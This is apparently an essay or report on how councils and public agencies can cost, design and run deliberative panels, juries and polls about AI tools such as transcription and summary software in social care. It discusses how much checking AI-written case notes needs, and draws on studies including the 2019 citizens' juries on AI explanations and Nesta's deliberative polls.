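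Parker argues that councils should protect the time saved so that social workers can use some of it for review. The simplest way is to count checking as work when setting caseloads. A social worker with 24 summaries a week and 30 minutes for each would then have 12 hours a week set aside for checking. Councils can also reduce how much correction drafts need. Dumfries and Galloway gave Beam 10 or 20 anonymised examples of good case notes to build its templates on, and Morgan says that choosing the wrong template causes drafts to include irrelevant details such as the weather and football results.

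### What it costs to involve affected people

Saving social workers' time doesn't give a council money to pay for things like a carer's bus fare. *AI Writing Assistant (Social Care)*, a government description of a drafting tool for inspectors, calls the tool's savings "non-cash-releasing", meaning that inspectors can spend longer on their evaluations or write more reports, but the organisation spends no less. Most savings from transcription tools are probably of this kind, so a council that wants to involve affected people needs a separate budget for it.

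Participants should be paid, since the officials in the room are. In Kuo and colleagues' housing study, the 21 participants received $60 each, or $1,260 in total. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Research, a public funder, suggested £75 for half a day and £150 for a full day in its 2022 guidance on paying members of the public. These payments may count as earnings and so reduce a person's benefits. Universal Credit generally falls by 55p for every extra pound of earnings above any allowance, so a claimant might keep only about £34 of a £75 fee. The council should explain this before a claimant agrees to take part.

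Many people have other costs too. A daughter who looks after her mother can't come unless someone else sits with her mother, and a sitter may cost more than the fee. Some participants need an interpreter, or a taxi because they can't use the bus. The discussion needs a facilitator who does not work for the team that bought the tool. Frontline staff need time away from their cases and someone to cover for them. An official has to take the conclusions to the supplier or the director and report back on what happened.

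The table gives illustrative budgets for a panel and a citizens' jury. The panel has eight affected people and four frontline staff, and meets for four half-days a year in a council building. The jury's 18 members, chosen to reflect the population, sit for four days to hear witnesses and make recommendations. Payments follow the 2022 rates, staff time costs £30 an hour, and follow-up takes up a tenth of the official's £50,000 post. The other amounts are assumptions.

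| | Panel, per year | Citizens' jury |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to participants | £2,400 | £10,800 |
| Travel and replacement care | £1,280 | £3,600 |
| Interpreters | £600 | £1,200 |
| Facilitators | £2,000 | £9,600 |
| Staff time | £1,920 | £2,400 |
| Recruitment, venue and food | None | £9,000 |
| Official to follow up | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| **Total** | **£13,200** | **£41,600** |

A citizens' assembly is bigger and costs far more. Climate Assembly UK brought together 108 people over six weekends in 2020 to discuss how the country should cut its emissions. It cost about £520,000, or roughly £4,800 per member. A council could hardly justify that expense for a note-taking tool, but it would be easier to defend for a national question, such as whether benefits agencies should use models to choose whom to investigate.

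The panel is cheap compared with ordinary checking. If one social worker spends ten hours a week checking summaries, at £30 an hour over 44 working weeks, that time also costs £13,200 a year. A panel could pay for itself if it found one recurring fault that every social worker in the council was correcting by hand. It could not replace their checks, because it would see only a sample of the records.

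The official's pay is the largest item in the panel's budget and the easiest to cut, because the panel can meet without her. But the participants' work is then likely to have no effect. Reviewers without their own staff, like the volunteers in Oakland, California, depend on other people to act on what they say.

Councils could also share the cost. If the 85 councils using the same transcription tool in 2025 had split the cost of the jury in the table, each would have paid about £490. The institute similarly wants central government to support evaluation by funding a "What Works Centre" that would collect evidence on AI in public services and set shared standards, so that each council does not have to start from nothing. A national body could test how well a tool works with different accents, but it would know less about one council's templates or how long that council's managers allow for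 checks.

### The case for lighter checks

The fair comparison for an AI summary is the note a busy social worker would otherwise have written. The Local Government Association's *Kingston Council*, a case study from south-west London, reports that social workers traditionally take few notes during a visit to keep the conversation personal. They then need longer to write the report. Morgan said his own case notes became shorter and less detailed as he gained experience and had less time. Paper notes also get lost. Few councils asked anyone to spend half an hour checking a handwritten note against what a family had said, so it may seem odd to require this for AI summaries.

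Suppose 100 unchecked AI drafts contain ten errors that matter, and 100 manual notes contain six. A two-minute check that catches four errors would make the AI records as accurate as the manual ones, and the social worker would still keep nearly all of the time saved. On these invented figures, the council could reasonably require no further checking. The real figures are unknown, but a council could find out by recording some visits, with consent, and comparing both kinds of note with the recordings.

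The comparison should also cover which people the errors harm. Transcription tools can be less accurate for people who have strong accents or speech impediments, or whose first language isn't English. Even if manual notes and AI summaries both average six errors per 100, the manual errors might be spread fairly evenly while the AI errors mostly concern the same minority, who would then be worse off than before.

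Careful checks also make people wait longer. Demand from new cases in Kingston has risen by about 14 per cent, compared with annual growth of 2 to 5 per cent across the country. In the time budget above, a 30-minute check meant staff saw six fewer people each week. One of them might fall at home while waiting for a handrail, and reviewers of AI outputs would not record the fall as an error. This risk is a strong objection to checking everything with the same care.

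The last objection is that heavy checking can cancel out the tool's benefit. Morgan accepts that a social worker may sometimes spend as long correcting a draft as she would have spent writing it. "And that to me is okay", he said. He can accept this because he bought the tool to make work better for his staff, but a council with a long waiting list might see no reason to keep paying for it. Some disabled and neurodivergent staff find the tools transformative, and they would also lose out if every draft needed an hour of proofreading.

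These objections show that councils should not spend 30 minutes on every draft, but they don't show that two minutes is always enough. If the longer check catches nine of the ten errors in 100 drafts, five more than the short one, it takes 2,800 more minutes, or over nine hours for each extra error caught. That is far too long to spend preventing a misspelt name in the minutes of a team meeting, but it is worthwhile if the error would lead to someone losing her home.

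### Matching the effort to the error

A workable rule is to base the level of review on how badly an error could hurt someone and whether anyone would notice and correct it first. If the harm is small and the people concerned will see the output soon, a quick read is enough. If the harm could be serious or hard to undo, the reviewer should compare the output with the original evidence and ask the affected person about it before anyone acts on it. For most outputs in between, the worker who had the conversation should read the full draft while she still remembers what was said, then send the person a copy. If a council can't provide the check an output needs, it should not use the tool for that output.

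Some councils already set limits like this. According to CASCAIDr, some do not allow AI transcription for statutory assessments, decisions about a person's mental capacity or work to protect people from abuse. Others encourage it for statutory work if the social worker reviews the output and the person has consented. Morgan began with his adult protection team because it had complex work and many vacancies. A ban is clear and takes few resources, but it denies the tool to teams that may need it most.

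Councils can also make errors easier to undo by keeping the audio longer, since a court may need it to settle what a parent said. In a blog post reported by Legal Futures, Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE warned that after deletion someone may also falsely dispute an accurate record, knowing that no recording exists. Dumfries and Galloway allows up to 90 days before deletion, compared with the 30 that are standard for some tools. A council could keep each recording until the deadline for challenging the decision has passed. But keeping hours of conversation from people's homes is a privacy risk, so this makes more sense for a contested care case than for a routine visit.

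The council should decide how long staff spend checking an AI-written meeting note by what people will use it for. Two minutes is plenty for the note of a weekly team meeting. If the tool puts a training day on the 14th instead of the 15th, one of the six people who receive the note will probably notice. The minutes of a child protection conference need more checking because a court may rely on them. If a social worker later quotes an ordinary team note in a report to the court, she should check that passage again, ideally while the recording still exists.

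A benefit sanction, which cuts a claimant's payments for not doing something the benefits agency required, needs much more care. Suppose a claimant misses an appointment and later explains on the phone that she was in hospital with her son. The AI summary of the call wrongly records that she gave no reason. She can challenge the sanction and get the money back, but she may fall behind with the rent long before that happens, and the repayment will not undo an eviction. An official should listen to the call and ask the claimant for her account before imposing the sanction. If this takes 45 minutes at £30 an hour, it costs £22.50, much less than a week's benefit for a single adult.

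The check also delays the sanction, but this does not hurt the claimant as long as the agency keeps paying her during it. Delay does much more harm to an older woman waiting for home care. The council could start her care after a quick check of the draft and finish the full check over the next fortnight. If the draft points towards refusing or reducing her care, the council should do the full check first. Starting care early will sometimes mean paying for help that turns out to be unnecessary, and councils with tight budgets will not like that.

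A screener who takes a call about a child has no safe default, because an unnecessary investigation can harm a family and waiting can leave a child in danger. The agency can't save money by checking later, so it needs enough experienced people on duty when the call comes in.

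## What deliberation adds to surveys and consultation

A council reviewing an AI tool has to decide how to ask people what they think of it. A questionnaire costs less than a meeting and reaches far more people, so a meeting is worth the extra cost only if people work out something there that they would not have written on the form.

Deliberation is structured discussion in which informed participants exchange reasons before they judge. The Alan Turing Institute's *Deliberative Values* quotes a looser definition: "mutual communication that involves weighing and reflecting on preferences, values, and interests" about matters of common concern. Two social workers complaining about a transcription tool over lunch might meet the looser definition, but they would meet the stricter one only if somebody had told them how the tool performs and asked them for a judgement. Green, Kingzette and Neblo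 note in their review *Deliberative Democracy and Political Decision-Making* that informal political discussions often fall short of the standards theorists set for deliberation.

Participants in a deliberation have to justify their values to each other and may change their minds, according to a 2012 article quoted in the DECIDERS Project's *Public Deliberation*. They may vote at the end, or an official may decide after reading their reasons.

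### What each method can tell a council

Suppose a council is considering AI summaries for care assessments. It could use any of six methods to ask people about them:

| Method | A question it can answer | What it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | What share of carers would accept the summaries? | What they would think after learning how the tool works |
| Written consultation | What objections do people want on record? | Whether an objection survives a good reply, and what people who never respond think |
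| Focus group | What worries carers, and how do they talk about it? | What they would recommend after studying the evidence |
| User testing | Can a social worker find and correct an error in a draft? | Whether the council should use the tool at all |
| Collective bargaining | On what terms will staff work with the tool? | What the people in the summaries need |
| Deliberation | What should the council do, and why, in the view of people who have heard the evidence and each other? | How common a view or an error is |

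The experiment surveyed 1,127 carers, so it measured how much carers value a human check with more precision than a panel of a dozen people could have. But the carers could not ask what the social worker in the story had missed.

Focus groups are easy to confuse with deliberation because participants talk to each other in both, but in a deliberation experts and decision-makers also respond to the participants. The RSA, a British charity that has run citizens' juries on AI, describes focus groups and consultations as one-way exercises in which people only give their opinions.

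Unlike the other methods, collective bargaining can bind the employer. A union might drop its objection to a tool in return for smaller caseloads, which is a reasonable deal for its members. Clients would also benefit from smaller caseloads, but they would have no say in what the union gave up.

A council will often need several of these methods. Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for public influence over data, gave council staff a talk called *Giving communities a powerful voice in governing AI*. The talk recommends linking different kinds of engagement over the life of a project and including managers, technical teams and frontline staff. For example, a survey might show that people with speech impediments are unusually unhappy with their records. A panel could then work out why, and user testing could show whether the supplier's correction works.

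### What makes a discussion deliberative

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, collected close to 300 examples of public deliberation and drew 11 principles from them, published as *Good Practice Principles for Deliberative Processes for Public Decision Making*. These principles are the closest thing to a common standard, but the OECD wrote them for groups of randomly chosen citizens advising on public policy, so a panel of staff and affected people has to adapt some of them.

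Participants need accurate evidence from a wide range of sources. If they have seen only the supplier's demonstration, they can't judge how well the tool works in practice. They should also be able to question the speakers and choose some of them. For example, a carer whose husband stammers may want to know whether anyone tested the tool on people who stammer, which the organisers may not have thought to cover in the briefing.

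The OECD recommends that participants deliberate in person for at least four full days, unless the organisers can justify less, with time between meetings to think. People new to a subject need a day or two just to learn enough to ask good questions. Four days is about right for deciding whether a benefits agency should use a model to choose whom to investigate, but far too long for discussing one heading in a template.

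A skilled facilitator gives everyone a chance to speak and moves people between small groups and the full meeting. Some participants will say things in a group of four that they would not say in front of twenty.

The OECD says participants should be a "microcosm of the general public", chosen at random and then balanced by characteristics such as age and gender. Organisers who rely on volunteers tend to get people who already care a lot about the subject. But a random sample of residents may include nobody the tool is used on. If 2 per cent of adults in an area receive council care, a random group of 18 has about a 30 per cent chance of including at least one of them. For a panel of affected people, the council could draw names at random from the people it has assessed, including those it turned down.

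Under the principles, authorities should publish the participants' report and give participants the final say over how their recommendations are worded. The principles do not specifically call for the reasons behind each recommendation or for the views of a minority. A council needs both, because an official who reads only that the panel opposes the tool cannot tell whether a longer deadline for corrections would have satisfied the panel.

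In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) warn against giving a transcript to a language model and presenting the output to the group as a record of what its members said. Practitioners told them that this puts a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own conclusions. A panel on AI summaries would have particular reason to write this record itself.

Finally, participants need to know what they are meant to produce. The OECD asks for a neutral question in plain language. "How can we get the most from AI summaries?" assumes that the council will use them, while "Should we use AI summaries for care assessments, and if so, on what conditions?" does not. The output can be a verdict or evidence for whoever decides. For example, the 11 members of Connected by Data's People's Panel on AI spent four days following events around a 2023 summit on AI safety and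 made seven recommendations to inform the debate. The OECD also wants the authority to commit publicly to responding or acting. Hall and Bryant, who have run local climate juries, write in *Doing with, not to…* that there is no point in starting without a firm plan for what comes next.

### One summary, two readings

Suppose an AI summary says that a man with multiple sclerosis "declined support with washing". The social worker who assessed him thinks this is accurate, because she offered him a morning carer and he said no. He thinks it is misleading, because the only slot was at six, when his legs are too stiff for him to stand. He had been too tired that day to explain this.

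If she reviews the summary alone, she approves it. If he reviews it alone, he may ask for a different word, and she may think he has changed his mind.

In a discussion, she asks what he would have accepted, and he says a carer at nine. He asks why the word matters so much. She explains that the council removes a "declined" need from the care plan, so nobody will offer him help with washing again until next year's assessment. He did not know this. She knew the rule, but had not realised that it affected people who wanted help at a different time. She then remembers two other clients who "declined" the six o'clock slot. The template has no place to record a conditional refusal, so many people may be losing help.

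They could see the fault only by combining his knowledge of the reason for his refusal with her knowledge of its consequence. A comments form would probably have led to his record being corrected. It would have exposed the wider problem only if somebody had asked them both the right follow-up questions, which would amount to a slow discussion in writing.

A council could cheaply test how often this happens. It could give the same 50 summaries to social workers and to the people described, ask each group to list the errors separately, and then bring them together. Suppose the social workers list 12 errors and the people described list ten, with four on both lists. The council then has 18 distinct errors before anyone meets. If the joint session raises the total to 23, discussion has added five. The other six errors that the social workers missed came from asking the people described, and the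 council could have done that with a form.

Deliberation might produce disappointing results because groups tend to talk about facts all the members already know and to neglect facts that only one person has, as Garold Stasser and William Titus showed in a 1985 experiment. A facilitator can reduce this risk by asking everyone to write down what they know before the discussion starts.

### The 2019 juries on AI explanations

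Another doubt about deliberation is whether people without technical training can give reasoned judgements about AI, or will just be for or against it. In February 2019 the ICO and a patient safety research centre at the University of Manchester commissioned two citizens' juries that offer some evidence. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the results.

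One jury met in Manchester and the other in Coventry. Each had 18 members and met for five days, and each juror received £500 plus £25 for expenses. On the first two days, an expert explained the possible trade-off between accurate decisions and explainable ones, and a lawyer explained data protection. Two more experts then argued, one for accuracy and the other for explanations. On the third and fourth days, the jurors discussed four situations in which an organisation had to choose between three imaginary systems. They then voted anonymously and listed up to three reasons. The table shows the combined votes of the 36 jurors.

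| Situation | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons fit their votes. They thought a stroke patient needs a quick and correct diagnosis and can hear the explanation later. For kidney transplants, one group compared the patient to a lottery winner, who needs to know that he has won but not the order the balls came up in. Accuracy mattered less in recruitment because jurors doubted that there is a single best person for a job. Explanations mattered more there because a rejected applicant can use feedback to do better next time. Jurors wanted offenders to know what to change, and some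 doubted that AI could judge anything as abstract as the potential to reoffend. According to the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019), no juror concluded that every AI decision needs an explanation.

These judgements are reasoned and vary with the setting, so the juries answer the doubt fairly well. Concerns also varied by setting in the RSA's earlier juries. The RSA's *Public services need citizen engagement on AI* reports that participants wanted accountability and human oversight in policing, worried about a lack of empathy in healthcare, and wanted an outside auditor for recruitment.

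It is less clear that the discussion produced the judgements, because the published results give the jurors' votes on the four situations only after they had discussed them. Surveys also find that people's views depend on context. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. Without any discussion, participants put parole decisions among the uses for which an explanation matters most. When they had to choose between explanation and accuracy, they generally preferred accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high.

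Offenders also have a lot at stake, yet most jurors gave up some accuracy for an explanation in their case. This suggests they considered something besides the stakes, such as whether a person can act on the explanation. But the surveys that forced a choice did not ask about criminal justice, so the two sets of results are hard to compare. The juries' clearest advantage is that officials can read why people chose as they did.

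The two juries also disagreed about recruitment, though they had the same facilitators and materials. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose the middle system, while Manchester's votes split six, six and six. A council that held only one of these juries might have reported a clear public preference or none, depending on the city.

The jurors were not a random sample either. The Jefferson Center, the American organisation that supplied the facilitators, describes the recruitment as random selection in *Citizens Juries Artificial Intelligence*. But van der Veer and colleagues report that 451 people answered advertisements, mostly on a job website, and the organisers chose 36 who roughly matched the English population and its views on automation. This balanced the jury by age, education and opinion, but everyone on it had volunteered to spend five days talking about AI.

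### Professionals who dominate and clients who defer

The jurors did not depend on the witnesses for anything. In a discussion about care summaries, however, a woman may sit opposite social workers, whose profession decides how many hours of help she gets. They also know the jargon and are used to meetings. The Scottish Government's *Participation A-Z D is for Deliberation* (2024) recognises the general difficulty that people bring different communication styles and skills to a discussion.

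Who dominates a panel matters because professionals and the public may want different things. Van der Veer and colleagues contrast their jurors with 170 physicians in an earlier survey, 88 per cent of whom preferred explainable AI. The physicians did not have to give up any accuracy for it, which may account for much of the difference. But they may also want explanations because they have to answer for the decision, and a panel led by physicians could easily assume that patients have the same need.

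Training can make lay people more confident about questioning AI developers. In Greater Manchester, residents learned how to scrutinise AI and then questioned businesses and researchers about their products in four sessions. Manchester Metropolitan University reports that the residents felt more confident about asking such questions afterwards, and that some businesses changed their designs or practices. These results are encouraging, but the gains in confidence were self-reported, and none of the residents risked losing home care by asking questions.

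Confidence does not help much if people have good reason to fear retaliation. The mother who said an agency stopped her visits with her children after she refused to release her medical records may have been able to speak up. For people in her position, the best protection is to keep their own caseworkers out of the room and to hold separate sessions before the joint one. An outside facilitator can then bring a criticism to the joint session without saying who made it.

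Separate sessions can also make professionals more candid. After the juries, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute held three roundtables for people who build, buy or use AI decision systems, one each for technical, senior and compliance roles, so that each discipline's views could emerge. At the technical roundtable, a participant suggested that if more people knew their rights, more might use them, and that some organisations would find this a burden. The participant might not have said this in front of benefit claimants, but claimants on a panel would want to know that some professionals think it.

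The evidence for separate sessions comes from practice. Researchers who met homeless people and county workers separately heard frank criticism, as did those who ran workshops only for parents. Neither team tested whether the same people would have spoken differently in a mixed group. Separate sessions are a sensible precaution with little downside, but they may not remove affected people's fear, since those people still have to deal with the service after the project ends.

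### Who frames the question

Organisers can influence the result before the discussion begins through the choices and questions they set. The choice between accuracy and explanation in the 2019 juries was partly artificial, because some accurate systems can be explained. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute accept that this choice, and the emphasis on the systems' accuracy, may have led jurors to undervalue explanations. They add that the questions may have encouraged jurors to think about the majority who receive correct decisions. Some roundtable participants asked whether jurors would have chosen differently if they had imagined receiving the wrong diagnosis themselves.

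For stroke, I doubt this last point would have changed much. Among 1,000 patients, the most accurate system makes 50 mistakes and the most explainable one makes 250. A juror who imagines being misdiagnosed should also notice that this is five times as likely with the explainable system. The false choice is a more serious problem, because no juror could vote for a system that was both accurate and explainable.

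The usual remedy is independent control. The OECD recommends that a team at arm's length from the commissioning authority make the final decisions about the process, and that a board representing different viewpoints oversee it where appropriate. The 2019 juries had most of this. A separate company designed and ran them, and three independent people checked every scenario, presentation and questionnaire for bias, but the framing problems remained. Independent reviewers can remove a loaded sentence from a briefing, but they may be less able to change a question the commissioners have already chosen.

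The choice of witnesses was also uneven. Jurors heard from a kidney patient and from someone who supports people after a stroke. For the other two situations, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender. This may have widened or narrowed the difference between the health situations and the other two.

A smaller jury shows the influence of a single expert. Kennedy, Steedman and Jones (2022), in *Researching Public Trust in Datafication*, brought 12 people together for a day to agree on criteria for trustworthy data systems. Two of the researchers gave the expert talks and the third facilitated. One of the five risks Kennedy described was that people defer to a system because it seems objective. The jurors asked most of their questions about this risk, then added six criteria, four of them directly related to it. None of the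 six was among their top five at the end of the morning, but the five they agreed on by the end of the day included a requirement that there always be human "fail-safes".

Most of the jurors' final list came from concerns they had raised before the talk, so they were not simply repeating what they had heard. But a council that wanted to show public support for a human in the loop could have got it by choosing a speaker who favoured it. Participants need the power to call their own witnesses and rewrite the question. The OECD's principles provide for calling witnesses but do not mention rewriting the question.

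### Whether groups polarise

Psychologists have long known that people who share an opinion often hold it more strongly after discussing it with each other. Kennedy and colleagues saw something similar when they asked jurors to write down their feelings during the day. After the first discussion, before any expert had spoken, those who had started with strong negative feelings felt them more strongly, and nobody felt more positive. After a talk that covered five benefits and five risks, most were ambivalent.

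This fits the idea that balanced information counteracts polarisation, but evidence from 12 people on one day, with no comparison group, cannot establish it. Chwalisz and colleagues go further, saying that decades of research suggest deliberation can make opinions less polarised. They work mostly for organisations that promote or support deliberation, and the research they cite mainly concerns citizens' assemblies and similar bodies, whose members start with a mixture of views.

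A panel on an AI tool may start with two camps, in which case the remedies conflict. Separate sessions make it safer for clients to criticise the service, but they also bring together people who share a grievance, and social workers who feel under attack may unite against criticism. Organisers could use the separate sessions only to collect examples and questions, with no votes or agreed positions until both groups had met, heard the same evidence and discussed particular summaries. Each person could then record a judgement privately, as the jurors did in 2019, so that a client who still disagreed with the social workers would not have to raise her hand in front of them.

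## Deliberating on a tool before it is adopted

Even a well-run discussion achieves little if a council has already signed a five-year contract for the tool. But there is little evidence to discuss before anyone has used the tool, and by the time there is, staff may depend on it. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described this dilemma in 1980. Three recent projects have tried to hold the discussion earlier, one inside American public agencies, one with samples of the British public and one with residents of Cambridgeshire.

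### A guided discussion inside the agency

Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Situate AI Guidebook* that many AI tools in public services fail because of choices agencies made before anyone built them. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, for example, used a fraud detection system for more than two years before realising that the system had wrongly flagged over 90 per cent of its cases. The guidebook is a set of questions for staff to discuss when somebody proposes a tool, and the discussion may end in a decision not to go ahead.

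The researchers wrote to 19 American agencies, four of which took part. They also recruited from three groups that advocate for people who use public services. Between November 2022 and June 2023 they worked with seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline staff and 11 community advocates. Some of the frontline participants were social work students with field experience, because the agencies could offer only a few of their own staff.

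Each participant picked a situation, such as deciding whether to adopt an algorithm that other agencies already use, and listed the questions an agency ought to discuss. A researcher put these on digital sticky notes. Participants saw earlier participants' suggestions only after this step, so that those ideas would not influence their own. Between sessions, the researchers merged duplicates and sorted the rest, ending up with 132 questions in four groups. The last column of the table applies a sample question from each group to AI summaries of care assessments.

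| Group | Questions | A sample question, reworded | What it could raise about care summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and intended use | 52 | If the tool did its job perfectly, what problems might it create elsewhere? | Faster assessments may only lengthen the queue for care |
| Societal and legal considerations | 38 | Can the people affected take legal action? | Whether people see the summary in time to challenge it |
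| Data and modelling constraints | 18 | Have the definitions in the data changed over time? | Whether "declined support" meant the same in older case notes |
| Organisational governance | 24 | Who would ideally monitor the tool, and who actually will? | Whether anyone has time to compare summaries with recordings |

The question about a perfect tool would have been useful at one of the agencies, where leaders asked for a model to find fraud in cases that nobody suspected. A developer recalled that they saw it as "this cool thing we could do", but it would have sent investigators more cases than they could handle. Better accuracy would not have solved this, because the team could not have investigated all the cases even if every one were genuine fraud.

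Other questions are about the agency itself. Staff have to say what biases they bring to the decision and what evidence they have that the problem exists. One leader recalled her agency claiming that "the community" informed its work, then realising that the people it had listened to were not necessarily the ones its decisions affected.

Kawakami and colleagues propose a process with four stages:

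1. The agency appoints a facilitator, who chooses which groups of questions to discuss and whom to invite.
2. The participants meet and discuss a selection of the questions. The facilitator notes disagreements, and questions that nobody can answer yet.
3. The facilitator writes a short report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, any follow-up work, and the main counter-arguments and how the agency will deal with them.
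4. The agency publishes the report, holds public meetings about it and takes anonymous comments online.

At five minutes each, all 132 questions would take 11 hours, so the guidebook marks some as priorities. The largest group has 52 questions, and its 19 priorities would take about an hour and a half. The researchers originally required everyone to agree on the recommendation, but dropped this after participants said it was impractical and unnecessary. This was probably an improvement, because a social worker's objection may go unrecorded if she has to agree before the meeting can end. The report template has a place for such objections.

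The frontline participants had different ideas about how to take part. One wanted attendance to be compulsory, because otherwise busy staff would skip the meetings and those who came would not be typical. She also thought frontline staff might prefer to meet on their own first and bring written concerns to the joint meeting. She said social workers are "our clients' best advocates but not for ourselves".

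One weakness of the process is that the public joins only at the fourth stage, when there is already a recommendation. Advocates helped write the questions, but the current version is for conversations among an agency's own staff. One advocate said this can lead to people giving feedback when "the tool is already created". An agency could easily invite a few affected people to the second stage, but they would need more preparation than the guidebook now offers, and Kawakami and colleagues leave this for future work.

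It is also unclear how much difference the questions make. The paper covers the guidebook's design but not its use by agencies. The agencies planned to pilot it, and the researchers say its effectiveness in practice needs study. Earlier research suggests that organisations rarely adopt toolkits of this kind. A fair test would give the same proposals, some with known flaws, to teams with and without the guidebook and count how many flaws each team found.

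### How a deliberative poll on one tool works

Nesta, a British innovation foundation, asks members of the public about a particular AI tool rather than AI in general. It uses deliberative polling, in which participants learn about a subject, discuss it in small groups and then record their opinions individually. Nesta's *The AI Social Readiness process* describes the steps.

An independent AI expert first uses information supplied by the developer to assess the tool against a standard list of risks, such as inaccuracy, unfair results and threats to privacy. Nesta turns the assessment into short videos, and its own team, an AI expert and the developer check the scripts for accuracy and balance. Other videos, on subjects such as what AI is, are the same for every tool.

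Groups of about eight people then meet, online or in person, for three and a half hours including breaks. A facilitator takes them through the videos, which cover, in order, AI in general, the service as it works now, the tool, its benefits and risks, and possible safeguards. They talk after most of the videos and vote on a tablet throughout. The nine discussions last between five and 12 minutes each, so a group talks for between 45 minutes and about an hour and three-quarters in total. The meeting is far shorter than the four days the OECD recommends, though the subject is also much narrower.

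Nesta adds up the votes and publishes a label, a summary that a public body can read before deciding whether to buy or keep the tool. The label shows five ratings, the main themes of the discussions and recommendations. A longer report includes the developer's reply.

Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* covers the first pilot, in May and June 2025. The tool was Consult, which the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence built to sort responses to public consultations into themes. Officials decide which themes to use. The 144 participants broadly reflected the UK population.

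The second pilot, in September and October 2025, was about Magic Notes, the transcription and summary tool that Beam sells to councils. Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* compares the views of 101 members of the public, in 13 groups, with those of 36 people receiving social care, in five separate groups.

### What participants thought of the two tools

The table shows how members of the public voted at the end of the discussions.

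| | Consult | Magic Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Felt positive about its use | 60% | 83% |
| Valued its benefits | 71% | 87% |
| Were comfortable with the level of risk | 42% | 72% |
| Thought the benefits outweighed the risks | 45% | 74% |
| Thought it would benefit the service | 67% | 86% |
| Chose human oversight as a top safeguard | 85% | 89% |

Perhaps surprisingly, people were more comfortable with Magic Notes, which listens to care visits, than with Consult, which sorts comments on government plans. Differences between the samples may partly explain this. In the Magic Notes pilot, 46 per cent of participants, including the social care users, already trusted public bodies to use AI responsibly when they arrived, compared with 34 per cent in the Consult pilot. The Magic Notes participants were also unhappier with the existing service. Only 13 per cent were satisfied with how social care works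 now, and many felt sorry for overworked social workers.

More than three-quarters of the Consult participants were still concerned about manipulation, where someone feeds a system misleading data to distort its results, after hearing how the developers planned to prevent it. One said it sounded like something the team hadn't "got to grips with". The developers replied that they would have specialists attack the tool to find its weaknesses, and that they were testing alternatives to the OpenAI model that many groups disliked. The low score for risk is reassuring about the method because it shows that participants do not approve of everything Nesta shows them.

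In the Magic Notes sessions, people worried most about inaccuracy. They expected the tool to mishear strong accents and social workers to stop noticing the errors. Two participants saw why checking might fail without needing research on automation bias or caseloads. If staff are too overworked to manage without the tool, one asked, "are they actually going to check the notes?" The other, a manager, admitted that their first thought about the time saved was to give each social worker five extra cases.

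Participants wanted social workers to ask permission every time, and councils to have a clear alternative for people who refuse. Many thought the tool unsuitable for victims of abuse. They also asked for random spot checks by managers and training that people actually take in. Several groups wanted councils to keep recordings longer than 30 days. The Consult groups wanted officials to check more of the responses when more depended on the decision, and to record how they chose the themes.

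Social care users voted much like everyone else, and 75 per cent were positive about Magic Notes. But they were more likely to mention mistakes in the notes social workers already write, and one said of the notes about her that "there's so much I feel has been missed off". They wanted to help test the tool and review its summaries, and suggested that councils share the reports or recordings with them. So Nesta recommended that Beam involve social care users in user research and future evaluations. Beam replied that some councils had already consulted service users in their pilots, and that it was exploring a secure website where residents could read their notes.

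Several groups complained that the discussion had come too late, since more than 100 councils were already piloting the tool. Most of the public would probably agree, since 77 per cent of the 2,050 adults in a separate Nesta poll in November 2025 thought it important or essential to consult the public before an AI tool is rolled out in social care. The discussion could still influence Beam's next version of Magic Notes and councils that had not yet bought it, but the other councils had already made their decision.

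### What the percentages can show

Most of what participants knew about Magic Notes came from Beam. The expert's assessment relied mainly on technical tests by Beam's engineers and on surveys and interviews from more than 50 council pilots, in which people reported their own experience. Participants heard that 93 per cent of social workers in the pilots valued the tool and wanted to keep it, and this strongly influenced them. One said, in effect, that the main thing was whether social workers saw the benefit. But social workers can like a tool that saves them hours and still miss some of its errors. The Ada Lovelace Institute did not publish its interviews about such errors until 2026, so participants could not have read them.

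Beam also reviewed the scripts, which makes sense because it knows the product best and factual mistakes in a video would waste everyone's time. The remedy for any bias this introduces is to show participants any disagreement that remains after the scripts have also been reviewed by a group with different interests, such as a disabled people's organisation or a social workers' union.

By the end of the sessions, trust that public bodies would use AI responsibly had risen from 46 to 58 per cent in the Magic Notes pilot and from 34 to 45 per cent in the Consult pilot. The reports describe no comparison group, so the rise may have come from the discussion, the videos, or the pleasant experience of being paid to give an opinion to people who listen. Nesta could test the effect of discussion by having some participants watch the videos and vote without talking to each other. It could also ask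 everyone again three months later, when the effect of a pleasant experience should have faded.

Participants were also less worried about the risks of each tool than about the same risks in AI generally. These were answers about two different things, so the gap does not show that participants changed their minds. Someone can think, both before and after a discussion, that AI in general is dangerous but a note-taking tool is not.

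There were only 36 social care users. If all of them answered, 75 per cent means 27 people, and the true figure among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 59 to 86 per cent. Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the answers as independent when people in the same group had heard each other's arguments. Nesta found no statistically significant difference between the service users and the public, but a simple comparison of percentages with samples of this size would reliably detect only a gap of around 25 points or more, so the result does not show that the two groups agree. The service users' comments about missing information in their notes are more useful than the percentage and do not depend on the sample size.

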